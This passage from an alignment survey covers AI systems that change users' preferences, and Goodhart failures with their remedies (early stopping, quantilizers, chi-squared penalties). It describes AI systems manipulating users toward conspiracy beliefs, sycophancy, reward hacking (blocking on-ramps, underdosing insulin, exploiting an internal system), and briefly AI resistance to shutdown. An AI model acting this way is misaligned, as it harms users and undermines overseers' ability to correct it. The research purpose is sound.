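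*Initial reward* ignores later opinions, so the system gains nothing by changing them for their own sake. It resembles training a reward model once and then optimising it over a long interaction. It protects Bob if he starts with his original views. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy material and would draw him back in if he lost interest. Retraining the reward model may not help, since Bob would repeat that he wants more. The system makes Derek a poet, as he initially wanted, and he then rates every step at −10 for as long as he remains one.

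*Final reward* seems reasonable because people often understand an experience better afterwards. But it favours showing Bob the conspiracy theories, because after one step he rates them at 100 if he has seen them, and rates doing nothing at 10 if he hasn't. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They think sycophancy is a likely result.

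The shopping chatbot trained with simulated hindsight also relied on later judgement. That worked because learning that a television lacked 8K resolution didn't change what the customer wanted from a television. Hindsight is much less reliable when the action changes the standard used to judge it. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait. Her expected gladness is a poor reason for not waiting, because it leaves out what she values when she makes the decision. In a later paper on nudging, Pettigrew takes up a related worry from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

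The last objective, *ParetoUD*, avoids having to decide who is right. It accepts a policy *π* only if every reachable reward function rates it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing:

*EU*_*θ*(*π*) ≥ *EU*_*θ*(do nothing) for every *θ*.

It picks a Pareto optimal policy from those that pass, with reward functions taking the place of environments. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes, because his original reward function loses 110 every time the system shows him a conspiracy theory. Under the same rule, Diana stays on the sofa.

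ParetoUD can still allow questionable influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. ParetoUD permits this, although Charlie's own rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5. It uses each reward function to compare two units of water with one at the same level of anxiety, so the comparison leaves out the harm of becoming more anxious. Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD harms no self, but this is true only if harm doesn't include the harm of becoming a different self. They acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about such changes.

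These examples are small and use numbers the researchers chose. They prove that every objective can fail, but they don't show how often each would fail with real people. The researchers also assume that the AI knows all the person's reward functions and how they change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even when the AI knows perfectly what people say they want.

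### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve it

A simple remedy for the failures of real-time reward might be to shorten the horizon until influencing people no longer increases the agent's reward. Researchers had disagreed about whether this works, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

First, some kinds of influence take many steps, so an agent with a shorter horizon can't learn them in training. MONA relies on the same fact to prevent multi-step reward hacking. A short horizon also leaves less time for the benefits of influence to make up for its initial downside, so a system that looks only two steps ahead doesn't try to influence Bob.

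They prove a more general result for cases with finitely many situations and two reward functions, where the AI can irreversibly change the first into the second. If the long-run average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. Each reward is calculated with the reward function in force at the time, so the system has a reason to make the person easy to satisfy.

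The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include the later losses that influence causes. Suppose ordinary news earns a reward of 2 at every step, while clickbait earns 3 once but disillusions users, reducing the reward to 1 at every later step. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, ordinary news earns 20 and starting with clickbait earns only 12, so a system with this horizon avoids clickbait, at least until the last step. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

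A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Disillusioned users click less, so the system can detect the harm. But Bob is delighted after his conversion, so the system would find no sign of a problem however far ahead it looked.

### Whether some preferences have more authority

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimality when preferences change. Designers must then either add value only where it is unambiguous, which may mean doing very little, or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh someone's different selves. An AI assistant might do the same without being optimal.

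Some philosophers would say that the search for a neutral formula was a mistake, because certain preferences deserve more authority than others. Parfit argues that a rational person must give priority to the values they now accept. He discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Parfit thinks it would be clearly irrational for the young man to give both sets of values equal weight, because he would be treating what he believes to be worthless as equal to what he believes to be justified.

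He limits the claim to values and ideals. From age 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he lost this desire without deciding that poetry mattered less. His argument about values doesn't cover such desires, though he thinks most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

An obvious objection is that people may become wiser. Parfit replies that someone who can predict a particular change of mind, and believes the later view will be better justified, has in effect already changed their mind. He finds it harder to answer the objection that people have no reason to assume they are more likely to be right now than at other times. But this doubt applies equally to other people's values, so it supports giving weight to everyone who is as likely to be right, not only to one's own future selves.

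Parfit's view is about a person making their own choices. An AI system could apply it by always following the values its user holds now, including the user's wishes about how to change. That would protect the original Bob, because he objects before the system has changed him. It would also allow Derek to stop writing once he hated it. But it would leave Diana on the sofa, and it would not help someone whose present values already result from manipulation.

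Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the goal should be what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state, so nobody can ask the idealised person what they want. This is a good objection to using the full ideal as a training target, but designers might still correct particular errors. If Bob's new preferences depend on false beliefs and Diana's don't, a system that judged both cases using accurate beliefs could tell them apart.

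Carroll and colleagues consider this kind of correction. They think separating beliefs from preferences is important but very hard, and that it still requires value judgements. Their comparison of Bob and Diana therefore shows that reward numbers alone can't identify the right answer, but there may still be a right answer, and someone who knew more about the two cases might be able to find it.

Later work has mostly accepted their diagnosis and looked for a target other than a fixed set of preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) agrees that the target remains underdetermined until someone decides which changing preferences should count. It proposes that the target include how people's judgements develop. Bob's satisfaction would then not be enough, because the process that produced it would also matter. Designers would still have to say which processes are good.

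Another proposal, from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is to align AI systems with social norms, which could allow a personal trainer to nudge a client but forbid an assistant to deceive one. Carroll co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent reply. Norms could settle many cases that preferences leave open, but they change too, and an AI system that serves many people might influence them. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that a group with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a system that aims to satisfy everyone could have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike.

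## How hard should an agent optimise a measure it cannot fully trust?

Optimising a proxy often improves the true outcome for a while before making it worse, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. An agent that stopped near the true outcome's peak would keep most of the gain, but the proxy score keeps rising past that point, so it doesn't show when to stop. "Goldilocks' Law" shows that some amount of optimisation helps, but not how much. To choose an amount, a designer needs outside knowledge, such as how far the proxy can differ from the goal or how risky the base policy is.

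### Why the goal rises with the proxy and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak with geometry. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a flat-sided shape. Each reward function has a direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's measures how much the two disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at any angle below 90° a small step in the proxy's direction also raises expected reward under the goal.

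Inside the shape, an optimiser can move straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually it reaches a side, which represents a limit on what any policy can do, and has to slide along that side. Sliding still raises the proxy, but it may lower the goal. Each additional side turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so more optimisation increases the risk.

The same thing can happen in a school that divides its time between test practice, *x*, and other teaching, *y*. Suppose the proxy is *x* and the goal is 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, which puts the two directions about 53° apart. The school first fills its spare time with test practice, then makes the easiest cuts to other teaching, and finally makes costly ones. For each unit of distance the school moves, the changes are:

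| Stage | Test practice (proxy) | Other teaching | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling spare time | +1.00 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Easy cuts | +0.92 | −0.38 | +0.25 |
| Costly cuts | +0.60 | −0.80 | −0.28 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the goal peaks when the easy cuts run out.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such peaks in small simulated tasks, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They mixed each true reward with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. In the rest, optimising fully was at least as good as stopping earlier. The 19.3% depends on which tasks and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real AI systems fail. The drop was less severe for short-sighted agents.

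### When to stop

The geometry leads to a stopping rule. Let *θ* be the largest angle that the goal's direction could make with the proxy's. The optimiser should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin *θ* × length of the proxy's direction.

In the school, the length is 1 and sin 53° is 0.8. The gain per unit of distance is 1.00, then 0.92, then 0.60, which is below 0.8, so the school stops at the peak, just before the harmful cuts. The rule works because a step at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction raises the proxy by cos *φ* per unit of distance. In the worst case, the goal's direction is at an angle *θ* on the other side of the proxy's direction, so the angle between the step and the goal's direction is *φ* + *θ*. The step then lowers the goal if *φ* + *θ* is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos *φ* is less than sin *θ*.

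If *θ* is right, performance on the goal never falls before the stopping point. The rule also picks the point on the optimiser's path with the best worst case, provided the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking. In the experiments, the rule prevented the decline every time.

The rule's safety came with a large loss of true reward, averaging about 10% in the random environments, 20% in the trees, 30% in the plainest grids and 44% in a grid with a cliff. The rule stops as soon as *any* goal within the angle would fall, even though most would still rise. In the four-fifths of experiments where the goal never fell, stopping early could only lose reward. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of bad cases accounts for most of the average there. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

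The protection can fail if the school gets the angle wrong. If the school believes that the angle is at most 30°, its threshold is 0.5 and it never stops. If it cautiously allows for 75°, its threshold is 0.97, so it stops when the spare time runs out and misses the gain from the easy cuts. Developers could estimate the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour, but the estimate has to hold for policies nobody has tried. Working out the frequencies can also take a lot of computation in a large environment.

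### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit optimisation without estimating the angle. Her *quantilizer* takes the actions in a base policy, such as the range of things a person might do, and ranks them by proxy score. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, weighting each action by how often the base policy takes it. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

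With a *q* of 1%, the quantilizer chooses from actions that together make up 1% of the base policy's behaviour. It therefore takes any one action at most 100 times as often as the base policy does. If the base policy does something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer does it at most once in 100. More generally, its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base policy's, for any measure of harm that can't be negative. A full maximiser has no such limit, and takes the disastrous action every time if that action has the highest proxy score.

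Suppose the proxy measures harmless actions exactly, and their values follow a standard normal distribution. The disastrous action has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and costs 100, but the proxy ranks it above everything else:

| *q* | Average value of the harmless actions chosen | Chance of disaster | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (base policy) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.65 |
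| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 100 | 1.64 |
| 0.1% | 3.40 | 1 in 10 | −6.9 |
| 0.01% | none chosen | certain | −100 |

Each tenfold reduction in *q* makes the disaster ten times as likely but improves the harmless actions less than the previous reduction did. The right amount of optimisation therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. If the disaster caused a loss of 10,000, even a *q* of 10% would be much worse than following the base policy.

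A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a forum page, thinks the most important part of Taylor's work is a proof that no method does better than a quantilizer when the designer wants to limit the worst case and knows only that the base policy's expected cost is limited. All the cost might come from whichever action the agent favours most, so the agent has to cap the increase in every action's probability at the same factor. A quantilizer raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions by the full factor allowed.

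Limiting how much more likely each action can become is stricter than limiting KL divergence, which averages over actions. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 was ten trillion times as likely as the base policy to choose an answer scoring above a million. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1% would be at most 100 times as likely to choose one.

### Where quantilizers struggle

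LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A comment on a post by the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

For single answers from a language model, though, best-of-*n* sampling already gives a similar guarantee, since drawing *n* answers can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the model gave the worst one 2% of the time. Best-of-four sampling returns it 7.8% of the time, just under the cap of 8%. With 100 draws, the cap would be 200%, which offers no protection.

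Quantilizing is harder to apply to long tasks. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with a *q* of 10%, a particular ten-action sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. Choosing from the top 10% of whole plans would keep the factor at 10, but the agent would have to compare complete plans in advance. MIRI reports that Taylor's ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

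The method also depends heavily on the base policy. If a person would do the same thing almost every time, the top 1% of their behaviour may contain nothing better. A careless base policy is worse, because the quantilizer can multiply its risks. With a base risk of 1 in 50 and a *q* of 1%, the bound on the quantilizer's risk is again 200%.

An agent that only has to reach a set score might do so by building a second agent that maximises the score without restraint. A quantilizer that uses human behaviour as its base policy will rarely do this if people almost never do it.

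### Keeping to situations where the proxy worked

A quantilizer's guarantee does not depend on how good the proxy is. The method in *Correlated Proxies* takes this into account, starting from the correlation *r* between proxy and true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces.

One of its test cases is a traffic simulation in which an AI system controls some of the cars. The goal is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But the system learned to block motorway on-ramps, which let traffic already on the motorway move faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under normal driving could not be used to predict how blocking the ramps would affect journey times.

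The remedy is to penalise behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, the guarantee is

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)].

Here *χ*² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy does something by how often the base policy does it, averaging this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtracting 1. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and a *χ*² of 0.36, the true reward has risen by at least 0.175. If the same proxy gain required a *χ*² of 1, the true reward might have fallen by as much as 0.125. Like Rényi divergence, *χ*² penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence.

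The method compares situations as well as actions. RLHF normally penalises differences in the actions a model chooses, but small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the system learned to give slightly less of it. Its doses stayed close to the base policy's while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual glucose levels catches this drift, which a penalty on unusual doses may miss. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower limit on the true gain.

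The experiments, published at a 2025 machine-learning conference, compared the two kinds of penalty. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better. The last task is a small game in which a robot waters tomatoes. Its proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a place where all the plants appear watered, even if they are not.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | *χ*² penalty on situations and actions | Training on the true reward |
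|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every task. With the *χ*² penalty, optimisation achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. Staying near the base policy prevented disaster in that simulation, but it gave the system no information about the omitted damage.

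These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results at the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength requires the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. But the theory suggests a strength based on the correlation, and the new penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions. They are harder to apply, though, since the researchers had to train a separate network to estimate how unusual each situation was.

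For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, penalising situations and penalising actions are equivalent. In that setting, the *χ*² penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, and the standard KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The researchers expect the choice to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but they did not test this.

### Uncertainty about the goal

The agent could also consider several possible goals instead of fully trusting one proxy, but this doesn't necessarily make it cautious. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot on a row of three squares. The robot believes there is a 50.1% chance that it should spend its time on the left square and a 49.9% chance that it should spend it on the right, and it can't find out which is correct.

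The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which gives an expected reward of 0.501 per turn. Moving back and forth, which looks fairer, would yield only 0.25 because the robot would spend half its time on the worthless middle square. Even someone who cares only about the right square should prefer a robot that stays on one side, as long as they don't know in advance which side it will consider more likely to be rewarded. The robot has made the best use of what it knows, even though the result looks like a Goodhart failure.

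Armstrong concludes that people fear such extreme choices because they know something about their values that the example leaves out, such as that most good things have diminishing returns. Suppose another turn on a square is worth 1/(1 + log *n*) after *n* turns there. After 100 turns on the left square, another is worth 0.18 if the left square is the correct one, while the first turn on the right square could be worth 1. The robot then keeps returning to both squares.

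A compromise can also be the best choice. If a new square is worth 0.7 under the more likely goal and 0.5 under the other, its expected reward is 0.60, so the robot goes there instead. But another square might be worth 1.5 under the more likely goal and −0.1 under the other. Its expected reward is 0.70, so the robot prefers it to the left square, even though going there does harm if the less likely goal is the true one.

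An average over goals also depends on their scales. A goal with a probability of 1% counts as much as one that is certain if its numbers are 100 times larger, so Armstrong recommends putting all the candidates on a common scale first. The hardest condition to ensure, in his view, is that the true goal is among the candidates and has a fair probability. Human values are complicated, so a learning method that favours simple explanations will tend to give them too low a probability.

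In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah points out that the robot's choice is best only because it can't learn more. If it could spend one turn asking which square is right, its expected score over 100 turns would be 99 points instead of 50.1. An agent that can ask should usually do so before guessing.

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which *Correlated Proxies* lists among methods that try to infer the true reward from the proxy and its context. Suppose designers write a reward for a garden robot that penalises driving over flowers, and their test garden has no pond. Taken literally, the reward gives no penalty for driving into a pond. A robot using inverse reward design would conclude that the designers hadn't considered ponds. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the true penalty was 1,000 points, it would accept losing up to 100 points on a detour.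 This works only if the robot knows which situations the designers had in mind.

### Revising the proxy

Designers can also replace the proxy before it does much harm. Neth discusses a version of this approach in which the proxy at each stage tracks only the features for which extra resources would increase true utility the most and the least, while the others stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this version can reach the best possible state, at least when compactness holds.

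In the content platform example, ad revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. An optimiser that trades well-being against revenue moves both to 5, which raises total utility from 16 to 18. With a new proxy, the optimiser then trades diversity against engagement in the same way, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. The fixed proxy led to a utility of only 14.1.

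Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and know how much each one matters. The designers used a proxy because they couldn't measure well-being. Using several proxies at once may help, but they can all miss the same feature.

He prefers a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things start getting worse, look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether the true outcome is rising or falling. The strategy may never reach the best state, and it can leave people slightly worse off if the outcome falls from the first step, but it prevents a long decline.

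Even that much knowledge can be hard to get, especially if the effects take time to appear. Suppose the true outcome peaks in week 10, then falls by 2 points a week, and people see the results six weeks late. They will have lost 12 points before they see any decline. Other events can also mislead them. A natural disaster might lower the outcome while optimising the proxy is still helping, or an improving economy might hide the damage. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but took over two months to notice that its models were exploiting an internal system.

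Noticing that a measure is failing also doesn't help if people can't stop using it. Neth mentions legal and institutional reasons for continuing, and an AI system might also resist being switched off. He cites some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play. He still considers this problem easier to solve than finding the ideal proxy for every state.

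An agent can combine early stopping with revision. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their rule to detect when more information about the goal would be valuable. The school that allowed for an angle of 75° would pause when its spare time ran out. If experts could then show that the angle was at most 53°, the school could safely make the easy cuts. Karwowski and colleagues explored this only briefly, but it could recover some of the reward lost by stopping permanently.

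### What each remedy must know in advance

| Remedy | What it must know | What it then offers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | The largest possible angle between proxy and goal | The goal never falls | Often stops much too soon |
| Quantilizer | A base policy with a low average risk | Risk at most 1/*q* times as high | Seldom finds very unusual solutions |
| Penalty on unfamiliar situations | The correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy | A lower limit on the true gain | Gives up good options in unfamiliar situations |
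| Averaging over possible goals | All plausible goals, with fair probabilities and scales | The highest expected value | May sacrifice the true goal |
| Switching between proxies | Every feature and how much it matters | The best possible state | Requires measuring nearly everything |
| Stopping at the first decline | Whether the outcome is getting worse, and soon enough | A limited loss | Some harm comes first |

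The correlation is probably the easiest of these to estimate, because developers can sample the base policy's ordinary behaviour and ask experts to rate it. The angle is harder to estimate because it covers every possible policy, including those nobody has seen.

A quantilizer requires no information about the proxy's errors, but its safety depends on the base policy's risk of disaster being low, which is difficult to confirm. To be 95% confident that a base policy causes disaster less than once in 10,000 decisions, developers would need to observe about 30,000 decisions without a disaster. Human behaviour may already provide such a record for everyday tasks, though not for tasks that only AI systems perform. MONA relies instead on an overseer's ability to judge single steps.

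Averaging over goals is the hardest to check, since no test can show that a list of possible goals includes the true one. It is most useful when the agent can keep asking questions. Stopping at the first decline needs the least preparation and suits mistakes that people can quickly see and reverse. It offers no protection if a single mistake could be permanent. In that case, the performance lost to a quantilizer or an early stop is easier to justify.
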